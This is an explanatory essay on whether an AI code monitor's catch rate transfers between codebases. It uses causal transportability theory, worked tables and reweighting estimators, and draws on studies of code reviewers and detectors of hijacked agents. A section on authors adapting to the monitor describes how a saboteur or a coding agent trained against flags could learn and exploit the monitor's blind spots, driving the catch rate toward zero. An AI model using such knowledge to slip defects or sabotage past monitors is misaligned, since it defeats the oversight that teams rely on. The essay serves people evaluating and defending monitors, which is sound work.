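# When an AI monitor's catch rate on one codebase holds on another

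## What a catch rate measures and what it means for one to transfer

AI monitors, usually built on large language models, read code changes or the actions of coding agents and flag any that seem harmful. Some review pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) and comment on them before anyone merges them. Others check each command from a coding agent and decide whether to let it run. Companies adopted both kinds as coding agents began to produce more than people could check by hand. Monitors look for defects, a term used here for ordinary bugs, security vulnerabilities and deliberate sabotage by an agent.

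A monitor's catch rate is the share of defective items that it flags. An item is whatever the monitor judges one at a time, such as a code change, a function or an agent's action. Medical statisticians call this sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. Computing it requires a set of items whose defects are already known, and such sets come from particular codebases.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's code reviewer on issues that people had already found in the company's own codebase and measured how many it caught. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. A firm that runs it on billing software has no comparable set of known issues, so the only catch rate it can use is OpenAI's. In this case, OpenAI's codebase is called the source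 and the firm's is called the target.

### The two-by-two table

An item is either defective or sound, and a monitor either flags it or lets it pass. Suppose a monitor has gone through 100,000 code changes, 1,000 of them defective, with these results:

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 775 | 1,980 | 2,755 |
| Not flagged | 225 | 97,020 | 97,245 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

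The catch rate, 775 out of 1,000 or 77.5%, comes from the first column alone and leaves a miss rate of 22.5%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the monitor flags, 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are defective, 775 out of 2,755, or about 28%. The base rate, the share of all items that are defective, is 1%.

A team can check precision on its own codebase because somebody looks at the flagged items anyway. For instance, OpenAI's engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which is a rough proxy for precision. A team can't calculate the catch rate from the alerts alone, because it also depends on the 225 defects the monitor missed, which are scattered among 97,245 changes that nobody had reason to open. Even the catch rate on the source codebase is usually based on the defects people happened to find, as Trębacz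 and colleagues say of their own test set.

Many monitors give each item a suspicion score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. With a language model, changing the wording of the instructions can have the same effect. The OpenAI team could move its reviewer along this trade-off by asking for only the most certain problems or for as many findings as possible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor with two stages, a fast filter tuned to block too much and a slower review of whatever the filter stops. The second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. A catch rate is therefore incomplete without the threshold, or the instructions that stand in for one.

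### Precision and the base rate

If the same monitor is used on a codebase where one change in a thousand is defective, it still catches 77.5% of defects and flags 2% of sound changes. Out of 100,000 changes, it catches 77 or 78 of the 100 defective ones and raises 1,998 false alarms, so its precision is now about 4%.

The general formula, for base rate b, catch rate c and false alarm rate f, is

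precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

The odds that a flagged item is defective equal the odds before flagging multiplied by c/f, which is about 39 for this monitor. When defects are rare, a tenfold drop in the base rate cuts these odds roughly tenfold. On a test set where half the items are defective, the same monitor would have a precision of 97%.

Attacks often make up a large share of a test set. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read an agent's record of tool calls, and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items. Real base rates can be far lower. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its own coding sessions in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many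 of them deliberate tests by staff. Alerts are not a count of actual misbehaviour, but unless the monitor missed nearly everything, serious misbehaviour occurred in well under one session in a thousand.

A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on which harmless sessions it sees. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% when the other sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were hard negatives.

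A fall in precision after a move to a new codebase is therefore no evidence that the catch rate fell. Precision can also stay steady while the catch rate changes. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 open-source repositories for 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. When the team raised the reasoning effort of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from lowest to highest, the model's catch rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3% while its precision stayed at about 7%.

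### Three meanings of "transfer"

*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) defines sensitivity at a threshold t as the probability that an item's score exceeds t, given that the item is defective and comes from the target population. A catch rate therefore depends on the monitor, the threshold and the population of defects, though the population is easy to leave out in conversation. Saying that a catch rate "transfers" can mean at least three things.

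The most demanding sense of transfer is that the catch rate is the same in the target codebase as in the source. A team needs this to estimate how many defects the monitor missed. If the team confirms 775 catches in the target and assumes the source's 77.5% catch rate, it will infer 225 misses. But if the monitor catches only half of the defects there, there are actually 775 misses.

A buyer choosing between monitors only needs the better monitor on the source codebase to also be the better one on the target. This ranking can hold even when the catch rates change. In the PROBE experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found 48.6% of the reference bugs in hono, a web framework, and 8.2% of those in sqlglot, a parser for database queries, and it came first on both. These agents audited whole repositories, which is harder than reviewing single changes, so the difference between repositories matters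 here rather than the level of the rates. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) compares seven models as code reviewers in five programming languages, and the same three have the highest catch rates, in the same order, in every language. The order is less stable among the lower-ranked models. Qwen3 Max caught between 37% and 41% of issues in four languages but 14% in C#, where it fell behind a model it had beaten in the other four. Its precision also fell sharply in C#, so a technical fault may explain the drop.

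The ranking of detectors can also reverse. Abbasi and colleagues compared a neural network that reads the sequence of an agent's tool calls with a plain logistic regression. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. When all the tools had appeared in the training data, the neural network scored 0.936 and the regression 0.879. With every tool name masked, the network fell to 0.674, below the regression's 0.787.

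A good AUROC in the target does not show that the catch rate has carried over. AUROC measures how reliably the monitor scores defective items above sound ones, but not where the old threshold now falls among those scores. Another detector in the same experiments caught about 80% of attacks on familiar kinds of task. When the team trained it without any banking sessions and then tested it on banking, its AUROC was still 0.917, but it caught only 34.5% of attacks at the threshold fixed in training.

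The remaining meaning is that the catch rate on the target codebase stays above a required floor. This is often what a safety argument needs, since it can tolerate a drop of known size. Whether the claim is true depends heavily on where the floor is set. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 historical changes that had introduced security flaws into nine large projects. The models found 63% of the flaws on average, and 45.2% on the worst project, the JavaScript engine V8. The average model therefore meets a 40% floor on all nine projects but misses a 50% floor on V8. Meeting a floor doesn't show which monitor is best, and monitors can keep the same ranking even if all of them fall below the floor.

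### What differs between codebases

Codebases differ in language, size, architecture, defect mix (the proportions of different kinds of defect), who or what writes the code, the context the monitor receives, and what the organization counts as harmful. Causal theorists would mark each difference as a separate node in a selection diagram. These differences tend to occur together, so it is hard to attribute a change in the catch rate to any one of them.

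Programming language probably explains less of the variation in catch rates between repositories than it seems to. Averaged over models, Paina and colleagues found catch rates of 25.4% on TypeScript, 12.0% on JavaScript and 10.8% on Python. But TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with type annotations, and within TypeScript alone the averages ranged from 6.5% on one project to 41.0% on another. The number of known bugs in a repository did not explain the spread either. Repositories that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others, so whatever the cause is, it lies mostly in the code and its bugs rather than in the quirks of one model.

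Architecture affects the catch rate because flaws are harder to find when their parts are far apart in the code. Yang and colleagues counted the files needed to understand each flaw. The models found 69.6% of the flaws that needed one file and 38.5% of those that needed five or more. The gap remained among changes of similar size. A codebase that spreads its logic over many modules will have more of these harder flaws. The effect of codebase size is hard to assess from these two studies, because PROBE leaves out anything above 200,000 lines while the security study includes projects with millions.

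A monitor's overall catch rate can differ between codebases with different mixes of defects, even if its catch rate for each kind of defect stays the same. The same eight models found 73.1% of memory-safety flaws, such as reading past the end of a buffer, and 51.5% of logic errors. If those rates held in a codebase whose defects were four-fifths memory-safety flaws and one-fifth logic errors, the overall catch rate would be about 69%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 56%. This calculation may overstate the effect of defect type, because about a third of the logic errors in the study come from V8, which may be hard for other reasons. Outside V8 the gap narrows for some models but does not close. Defect mix also depends on language. Python, JavaScript and TypeScript manage memory for the programmer, which rules out most memory-safety flaws.

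A monitor's catch rate may depend on whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code, and on which agent. OpenAI's reviewer consistently recovered more of the known issues in human-written code than in code written by Codex, its own coding agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents and by people working in the same repositories, and on several measures code quality differs more between agents than between agents and humans. A team that switches to a different coding agent may therefore change its target even if it keeps the same monitor.

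Context means the information and tools a monitor has besides the item it is reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model with access to the whole repository and the ability to run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than the same model with only the changed lines. The difference was larger in PROBE, where GPT-5.6 Luna found 0.9% of the bugs when it audited each repository in a single session and 7.6% when the researchers divided the files among many sessions and supplied background on the project. An organization that installs a well-tested model but withholds the repository because of cost or confidentiality is in effect running a different monitor from the one that was tested.

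Organizations also disagree about what a defect is. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each customer can tell the monitor which servers and repositories to trust and which kinds of action to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that the same upload of code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the repository is the team's private one or a public one. Whether overlooking a bug counts as a miss also depends on whose list of defects one uses. A panel of AI judges, whose verdicts mostly agreed with a human grader's, confirmed as real 84% of the PROBE findings that matched nothing the maintainers had fixed. At the maintainers' current pace, most of those bugs would stay in the code for another decade.

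A catch rate also depends on what counts as a catch. Yang and colleagues gave credit only when a model explained the actual cause of the flaw. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different problem in the right file. If they had counted those reports as catches, the average catch rate would have been about 88% instead of 63%.

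## Causal theory: when a catch rate carries over

Any difference between two codebases might make a catch rate measured on one wrong for the other, but a list of differences doesn't tell a team when it can safely use the number. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, found the same gap in writing about whether scientific experiments generalize. Most of it describes "threats", or things that could go wrong, and very little gives "licensing assumptions", or conditions that would justify carrying a result over. They think researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" partly because citing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites critics to imagine how it might fail.

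The theory of transportability comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal diagrams, and Elias Bareinboim, who was his doctoral student. Given stated assumptions about how two populations differ, it provides a way to determine whether a result from one can be used to calculate the correct figure for the other, and by what formula.

### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

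Their opening example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures how well a treatment works in each age group. Doctors want the average effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, then

effect in New York = sum over age groups of (Los Angeles effect in the group × New York share of the group).

This is a transport formula. Suppose the treatment helps 60% of younger people and 30% of older people. It then helps 51% of residents in a city where 70% are younger, and 45% in a city where half are. Demographers have made corrections like this for about a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim add a way to tell when the correction is right.

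A selection diagram is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, with added square nodes. Each square points at a variable that may come about differently in the two populations. In the example, one square points at age and none points at the outcome. The missing square matters most, because it stands for the assumption that age-specific effects are the same in both cities. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, therefore describe a selection diagram as a carrier of invariance claims. Putting a square on every variable would mean assuming that the populations share no mechanisms, and then nothing could carry over.

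The formula is valid if some set of measured variables blocks every path between the squares and the outcome. Including a variable in the set normally blocks any path that runs through it. The exception is a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head. That path is already blocked, and including the variable or one of its effects opens it. For an experiment, Pearl and Bareinboim apply this test after deleting the arrows into the treatment, because randomization removes the usual influences on who gets it. In the trial example, the only path from the square to the outcome runs through age, so age is enough.

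*Variable selection for transportability* (2019) lists a second requirement, positivity, meaning that every group in the target must also occur in the source. A trial that enrolled nobody over ninety provides no effect estimate to reweight for people of that age.

### From causal effects to conditional probabilities

Pearl and Bareinboim built this theory for causal effects. They assume that researchers can run experiments in the source but can only observe the target, and the quantity they carry over is P(y | do(x)), the probability of outcome y if somebody sets the treatment to x for everyone. A catch rate has a different form. It is an ordinary conditional probability, P(flag | defective), which describes how often the monitor flags defects that arose by themselves. (Planting a defect for a test is an intervention, so planted defects yield a "do" probability.)

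*Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) extends the theory to conditional probabilities, including those that a classifier estimates. Observation alone may never reveal a drug's effect in New York, but a team could measure a classifier there if it collected enough data. The reason to use transport for a classifier is that it reduces what the team has to measure, a benefit that *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) also stresses. The mathematics is also simpler, because the analyst doesn't need the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for handling interventions, and can read from the diagram which variables are independent of which others. The diagram must still be causal, because data from two populations can show that they differ without showing which mechanism is responsible.

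*From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) completed this part of the theory with an algorithm that takes source data, a limited set of target measurements and the diagrams, and returns a formula whenever one exists. In the paper's example, an internet company wants to predict who will buy a product in a new country, given the type of advertisement they see. If only the customers' ages differ, census figures are enough to correct the old prediction. If the company chooses advertisements differently there, it needs data on the new way of choosing. If people's buying behaviour differs, it must build the prediction from scratch with data from the new country.

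### A diagram for a monitor

For a monitor, the diagram can be a chain of four variables: whether the item is defective, what kind of defect it has, the code that the monitor sees, and the flag. A developer makes a mistake or an agent sets out to do harm, the resulting defect shows up in the code, and the monitor reacts to that code. Squares mark differences between codebases and can point at any variable in the chain.

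The last arrow is easier to defend than most arrows in medicine because a team can copy a monitor, while a doctor has to hope that patients in another city respond to a drug the same way. With the same model, instructions and threshold, the same input has the same chance of a flag on any codebase. The diagram therefore needs no square pointing at the flag unless the vendor updates the model or the team changes its settings. If a company withholds the rest of the repository, that is a difference in the code the monitor sees.

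In any codebase, simple arithmetic splits the catch rate by kind of defect:

P(flag | defective) = Σₖ P(flag | kind k) × P(kind k | defective).

Whether the number carries over depends on which of these factors the squares can reach.

In the first case, the codebases differ only in their base rate, so the single square points at "defective". The catch rate is calculated only over defective items, which holds that variable fixed and blocks the path from the square to the flag. Both factors are the same in source and target, so the catch rate carries over unchanged. Pearl and Bareinboim call this direct transportability.

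This situation is probably rare in software. Most things that lower the base rate also change the defect mix. A test suite removes the bugs that tests find easily, and a type checker removes type errors, so the remaining defects are fewer and of different kinds.

If the defect mix differs, the square points at the kind of defect. Restricting attention to defective items no longer blocks the path, because the difference enters further down the chain. Knowing the kind does block it. The catch rate for each kind is then the same in both codebases, and only the shares change:

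target catch rate = sum over kinds of (source catch rate for the kind × target share of the kind).

A third possibility is that defects of the same kind are harder to see in one codebase than in the other. A missing permission check is easy to notice where every function calls the check by name, but much harder where a framework applies the checks through a configuration file. Here the square points at the code that the monitor sees, and knowing the kind of defect doesn't block the path, though knowing the code itself would. To use the code, the team would have to collect defective items from the target, run the monitor on them and count the flags, which means measuring the catch rate again. The source data therefore don't justify carrying the catch rate over, just as in Correa and Bareinboim's example of customers whose buying behaviour differs.

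A difference in what counts as a defect has the same consequence. Someone judges whether an item is defective by reading the code and applying the organization's policy, so arrows run from both the code and the policy to the verdict. Restricting attention to defective items therefore opens the path between policy and code, because the policy affects which items enter the calculation. Suppose a monitor catches 155 of the 200 items that one company calls defects, or 77.5%. A second company, with identical code, counts 50 more items as defects, such as missing input checks that the first company tolerates, and the monitor flags 5 of them. Its catch rate there is 160 out of 250, or 64%, although neither the code nor the monitor has changed. The testers could correct for this by relabelling the source items under the second company's policy, provided they kept the items that the first company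 called sound.

### A changed defect mix, worked through

Suppose the source codebase has 200 known defects. Some are local, meaning the changed lines are enough to reveal them, and finding the others requires wider context.

| Kind of defect | Source defects | Caught | Catch rate | Share in source | Share in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 150 | 135 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Needs wider context | 50 | 20 | 40% | 25% | 70% |
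| All | 200 | 155 | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |

The target catch rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. The monitor catches each kind of defect at the same rate as before, but it now misses 45% of defects overall, twice the earlier 22.5%. Each shift of ten percentage points in the mix from local to wider-context defects lowers the catch rate by five percentage points.

The new figure is also less certain. The 95% margin of sampling error rises from about 6 points either way for the original 77.5% to about 10 points for the 55%, because 70% of the weight now falls on only 50 source defects. A second source codebase with many wider-context defects could help, if its catch rate for those defects also carries over. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) recommends combining studies in this way, taking from each the components it shares with the target. He criticizes ordinary meta-analysis for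 averaging results from dissimilar populations to draw conclusions about yet another population.

A buyer who only needs a minimum catch rate may not need to know the mix. If the rates for each kind hold, the catch rate lies between 40% and 90% in any codebase that contains only these two kinds. But the mix can change which monitor is better. Suppose a rival catches 80% of local defects and 60% of the others. It scores 75% on the source, slightly worse than the first monitor, but 66% on the target, which is clearly better. A monitor keeps its lead under every mix only if it catches at least as large a share of each kind.

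The target shares must describe all defects in the target codebase, including those the monitor missed. In this example, a team that looked only at confirmed catches would see 27 local defects for every 28 that need wider context. If it used those proportions as the target shares, it would estimate a catch rate of about 65%. The assumption that justifies the formula also lets the team correct this error, since 27 catches at a 90% catch rate imply 30 local defects, and 28 catches at 40% imply 70 that need wider context.

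Positivity can fail as well. Suppose 30% of the target's defects are local, 50% need wider context, and 20% are race conditions, which depend on the timing of parallel operations. If the source had no race conditions, its data can only narrow the target's catch rate to between 47% and 67%. The first two kinds contribute 47 percentage points, and the race conditions could add anything from 0 to 20.

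### Where reweighting fails

The formula corrects only for the mix of defects. Suppose the target also has longer functions and fewer comments, and the monitor there catches 70% of local defects and 20% of the others. The true catch rate is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%. The formula still gives 55% because it uses the source's catch rate for each kind of defect, and even a perfect count of the target's defect mix would not reveal the error.

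The catch rate within each kind can fall because the kinds were poorly chosen. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this in their second example, where age changes how people respond to a treatment, but researchers know only how well each person speaks the language. A New Yorker at a given skill level may be much older or younger than someone in Los Angeles at the same level, so the treatment's effect at each skill level may differ between the two cities.

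Categories of software defect can be stand-ins of this sort. Suppose the monitor's catch rate depends on whether a flaw is local, at 90% for local flaws and 40% for others, as before, but the team records only whether a flaw concerns memory safety. If 80% of memory-safety flaws are local in the source, the monitor catches 80% of them there. If 40% are local in the target, it catches 60%. Dividing the flaws more finely would restore the formula, but the team would have to know which division to use. Yang and colleagues found that catch rates fell as flaws spread over more files, so the number of files is a plausible candidate.

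The same example shows that reweighting can introduce an error. If both cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the average effect is the same in both and should not be adjusted. Likewise, a target might have the same real mix as the source, 75% local, while its staff label defects differently and record only 30% as local. The true catch rate there is 77.5%, but reweighting by the recorded labels would lower the estimate to 55%. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any data compatible with the diagram for language skill are also compatible with the diagram for age. Two teams with identical data could therefore need different formulas, and they could only tell which by knowing how the labels were produced.

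### Predicting from causes and from effects

The chain from defect to code to flag assumes that the defect comes first. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) showed why this order matters. Some predictors infer effects from causes, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. Others infer causes from effects, which Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal prediction. Their example is recognizing a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produced the image. They assume that how often a cause occurs and the mechanism that turns it into an effect carry no information about each other, so one can change while the other stays fixed.

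van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, works out what follows for medical tests. A change in case mix, on this definition, is a change in how common the causes are, with the mechanism left alone. Two properties of a predictor respond to it differently. Discrimination is how well the predictor separates positive from negative cases, and it includes sensitivity (the catch rate). Calibration is whether the predicted probabilities are right, so that a tenth of the items with a score of 10% turn out to be defective.

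| What the predictor works from | What changes between settings | Discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects, as in diagnosis | How common the condition is | Stays the same | Changes |
| Causes, as in prognosis | How common the risk factors are | Changes | Stays perfect if it was perfect |
| Signs that share a cause with the outcome | How common the shared cause is | Changes | Changes |

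The first row holds because sensitivity depends only on how the features are distributed among positive cases, and changing the number of positive cases doesn't change that distribution. This is the base-rate case again, and it doesn't guarantee the same sensitivity when the mix of defects changes.

Which row a monitor belongs in depends on what it is meant to catch. Deliberate sabotage resembles the handwritten digit, because the intention to open a back door produces the code. Ordinary bugs are harder to place. We can say that a programmer's misunderstanding produced the faulty code, but we can equally say that the defect is a consequence of the code, since a function reads past the end of a buffer because of how it is written.

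On the second reading, a monitor can be perfectly calibrated on every codebase and still lose most of its catch rate when it moves to a new one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes in the source codebase look risky and have a 60% chance of a defect each, while the other 900 have a 5% chance. A monitor that flags only the risky changes would catch 60 of the 105 expected defects, or 57%. If the target codebase has the same probabilities but only 20 risky changes in 1,000, the monitor would catch 12 of the 61 expected defects, or 20%.

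Shared causes are common in software too. A rushed team may write terse commit messages and more bugs. A monitor that has learned to treat terse messages as a sign of bugs will do worse where people write them out of habit. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, study a version of this problem where the label causes the features, but a hidden common cause also links the label to some of them. Those links change when the hidden cause becomes more or less common, so predicting a label from its effects doesn't guarantee a stable catch rate either.

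The evidence for the medical theory is suggestive but thin. Van Amsterdam used a published review of heart-disease models to compare each model's AUROC in its original study with its AUROC in later ones. The relative change varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which is the direction the theory predicts. But only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the review had no usable figures on calibration. Van Amsterdam also concedes that reviews of real diagnostic tests do find that sensitivity changes with how common the disease is, which doctors call the spectrum effect.

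According to the paper, if a vendor's monitor has the same discrimination and calibration across several test codebases, the likeliest explanation is that the codebases were alike. A stable catch rate is more impressive when the base rate, and with it the calibration, has clearly shifted.

### Whether a catch rate belongs to the monitor

Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, argue that a test's sensitivity and predictive value (the medical name for precision) both result from how common various other causes are in the population, so neither is intrinsic to the test. Medical textbooks, by contrast, often treat sensitivity as a fixed property of the test and only predictive value as varying with the population.

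Sadatsafavi and colleagues' main example is a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In their model, a person develops the disease if a cause required in every case is present along with either the variant or an alternative cause, such as the effects of smoking. With illustrative figures for the source population, the variant has a sensitivity of 69.0% and a predictive value of 30.0%. In a target population where the variant and both other causes are somewhat more common, the sensitivity is 68.2% and the predictive value is 40.0%. Carrying over the predictive value would give an estimate ten points too low. Carrying over sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate) and adjusting for the higher disease rate would give a predictive value of 42.9%, which is closer but still wrong. In simulations of many pairs of populations, they found that no method was best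 for every pair.

For a diagnostic test the arrow runs from disease to result, and their model becomes

positive result = (disease or alternative cause) and required conditions.

A monitor fits this form well. The required conditions might be that the relevant file is within its view and that its tools run. An alternative cause is anything harmless that looks suspicious, such as an unusual coding style. If these factors occur independently of the defects, the catch rate is the share of items for which the required conditions hold, and the false alarm rate is that share multiplied by the frequency of alternative causes.

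The monitor in the earlier two-by-two table has a catch rate of 77.5% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If it moves to a codebase where the required conditions hold for only half of the items, its catch rate falls to 50% and its false alarm rate to about 1.3%. The team would see fewer false alarms and might well conclude that the monitor had improved. On this account, a claim that a catch rate carries over is a claim about file layout, tools and whatever else the monitor needs to react.

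### The objection that nobody knows the true diagram

This method requires knowing where the squares belong, and nobody knows that for two real codebases. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that the theory requires more of the analyst than an ordinary causal diagram does, because the analyst must judge two populations and how they differ. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that algorithms might help infer missing diagrams from data. That can help only in part because, as the language-skill example shows, some diagrams with different formulas fit the same data equally well.

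Their main reply is that the analysis shows which knowledge is needed for a conclusion and how sensitive the conclusion is to missing knowledge. This reply works well against anyone who uses a catch rate without adjusting it.

That person is also assuming a diagram, without stating it, in which no square points at the defect mix or at the code. If the diagram is written down, a colleague can object that the target uses a different web framework, and the two of them can discuss whether that changes how visible the defects are.

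The reply works less well as a defence of any particular catch rate. Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and for most pairs of codebases it would be hard to justify leaving the square off the code that the monitor sees. With the square there, the theory implies that the catch rate has to be measured on the new codebase, which is useful to know before signing a contract but doesn't supply the rate itself.

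Another weakness is that a square shows that two codebases differ but not by how much, so a trivial difference in how visible defects are rules out carrying over the catch rate as completely as a huge one. The statistician Andrew Gelman prefers hierarchical models, which let a quantity vary between settings and estimate by how much. Bareinboim asked what guarantees such methods offer, and Gelman replied in *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* (2012) that they offer none, and that no other method does either. Even with very few settings, Gelman would use a reasonable guess at the amount of variation.

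The two approaches are easy to combine in the worked example. Suppose the catch rate for each kind of defect varies between codebases with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, independently for the two kinds. The formula from the diagram still gives an estimate of 55% for the target, but allowing for this variation widens the margin from about 10 points to about 18, for a range of 37% to 73%. The standard deviation is a guess here and needs evidence from several codebases.

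### Authors who adapt to the monitor

So far we have assumed that whoever writes the code pays no attention to the monitor. Schölkopf and colleagues consider their independence assumption plausible for a mechanism of nature that "does not care what we feed into it". The assumption also requires that the input not depend on the mechanism. It fails when an author learns what the monitor misses and writes code accordingly. The author might be a saboteur, a coding agent penalized for flags during training, or an engineer tired of the monitor's comments.

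Pearl and Bareinboim give a medical example of a population that changes over time in one place. Researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, and drug makers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol. The distribution of cholesterol changes because people acted on the finding, so the old data no longer describe the population. Similarly, installing a monitor can turn the source codebase itself into a new target.

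How far this lowers the catch rate depends on what the authors can change. If they can choose only the kind of defect, the monitor in the worked example still catches 40% of defects even when every author switches to those that need wider context. The team can measure the new mix and apply the formula again. If authors can also choose among defects of the same kind, the catch rate can fall to zero. The monitor misses 10% of local defects, and an author who can tell which ones will write only those. Jiang and Veitch note that for any predictor, an adversary can construct a setting in which it does poorly.

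In the diagram, adaptation is an arrow from the monitor back to the code. A square on the code marks a difference between codebases that a team could measure once and then allow for. The arrow makes this difference depend on which monitor the team installs and how much the code's authors have learned about it, so even a catch rate measured on the target codebase can go out of date. Authors can search for the monitor's gaps by trial and error if they see every verdict, but they have to guess if they get no feedback.

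## Estimating a catch rate from unlabelled code

Reweighting by kind of defect requires the target codebase's defect mix, which a team that has never audited its code doesn't know. The team can still measure the size of every past change, list the files it touched and run the monitor on it, but can't tell which changes were defective. Medical researchers face the same problem when a hospital has its patients' records but doesn't yet know who will fall ill. In their 2024 paper on combining studies, Steingrimsson and colleagues gave conditions under which such records are enough to estimate a test's sensitivity, and the result applies directly to a monitor's catch rate.

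### Two assumptions and a formula

The method assumes that items with the same measured features have the same chance of being defective in the target as in the source, which statisticians call conditional exchangeability. It also assumes overlap (the positivity requirement again), meaning that every combination of features found in the target can occur in at least one source, so no single source has to cover the whole target.

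Write m(x) for the chance, estimated on the source, that an item with features x is defective. Then

target catch rate = (sum of m(x) over flagged target items) / (sum of m(x) over all target items).

The denominator is the expected number of defects in the target, and the numerator is the expected number of those defects that the monitor flags. The team can see every flag and takes m(x) from the source, so it doesn't need to label the target. The formula holds regardless of how good the monitor is.

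The weighting estimator reaches the same quantity from the other side, by reweighting the labelled source items until they resemble the target. Each source item gets a weight w(x), the odds that an item with its features comes from the target rather than the source:

target catch rate = (weighted number of caught source defects) / (weighted number of source defects).

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, propose getting these odds from a classifier trained to tell source items from target items. This avoids estimating how common each combination of features is, which becomes very hard when there are many features. The odds also depend on how many source and target items the team sampled, but that only multiplies every weight by the same constant, which cancels in the ratio.

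### An example with two sizes of change

Suppose the only feature is whether a change is small or large.

| | Source changes | Defective | Caught | Target changes | Expected defects | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8,000 | 40 | 34 | 3,000 | 15 | 12.75 |
| Large | 2,000 | 80 | 48 | 7,000 | 280 | 168 |
| All | 10,000 | 120 | 82 | 10,000 | 295 | 180.75 |

The catch rate is 68.3% in the source and an estimated 61.3% in the target. The weighting estimator also gives 61.3%, with a weight of 0.375 for each small source change and 3.5 for each large one.

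A catch rate is an average over defects, so the two groups' catch rates should be weighted by their shares of the target's expected defects. Weighting them by their shares of the target's changes gives the wrong answer, 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 60% = 67.5%. Because 95% of the target's expected defects are in large changes, the correctly weighted estimate depends almost entirely on the source's 80 large defective changes. Its margin of sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 8 for the original figure.

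The 2021 paper would call change size a prediction error modifier, meaning a feature that the size of a model's errors depends on. If the monitor caught 68.3% of defects in small changes and in large ones, the target's mix of sizes wouldn't affect the catch rate. A team can therefore ignore differences between codebases that don't affect the monitor's errors. Which differences do affect them depends on the monitor, and the team can use the source's labels to find out.

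With more than a few features, the team has to estimate m(x) and w(x) with statistical models, and either may be wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both models, and with enough data it gives the right answer if at least one of them is right. It takes the defects that m(x) predicts in the target and adds the errors that m(x) makes on the source, weighted by w(x).

Suppose the team's defect model ignores size and gives every change the source's average 1.2% chance of a defect. It predicts 120 defects in the target. On the source, it predicts 96 defects among small changes, but there were 40, and 24 among large ones, but there were 80. The weighted errors, actual minus predicted, are 0.375 × (−56) = −21 and 3.5 × 56 = 196. Adding them to 120 gives the correct total, 295. The same method corrects the estimated number of catches. It can't fix a failure of exchangeability or overlap, because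 its defect data come only from the source.

In simulations with three source studies, all three estimators were nearly unbiased, while pooling the sources was off by between 6% and 200%, depending on the measure. Steingrimsson and colleagues also applied the estimators to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years, using two American screening trials as sources. The target was everyone in the country who met one trial's entry criteria, represented by 219 people from a national health survey. Sensitivity was 61% in the pooled trials, and the three estimators gave 83% or 84% for the target. The false alarm rate rose from 33% to about 60%, while the AUROC stayed close to 0.7. The people in the survey had smoked for longer and had more illnesses, which probably pushed more of them over the fixed threshold. But the analysis had no data on who in the survey later developed cancer, so we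 can't check whether 84% is right.

### Coarse groups and missing groups

Two changes of the same size can get different verdicts, because the monitor has access to much more than size. The team must therefore also assume that, within each of the two sizes, the monitor catches the same share of defects in the target codebase as in the source.

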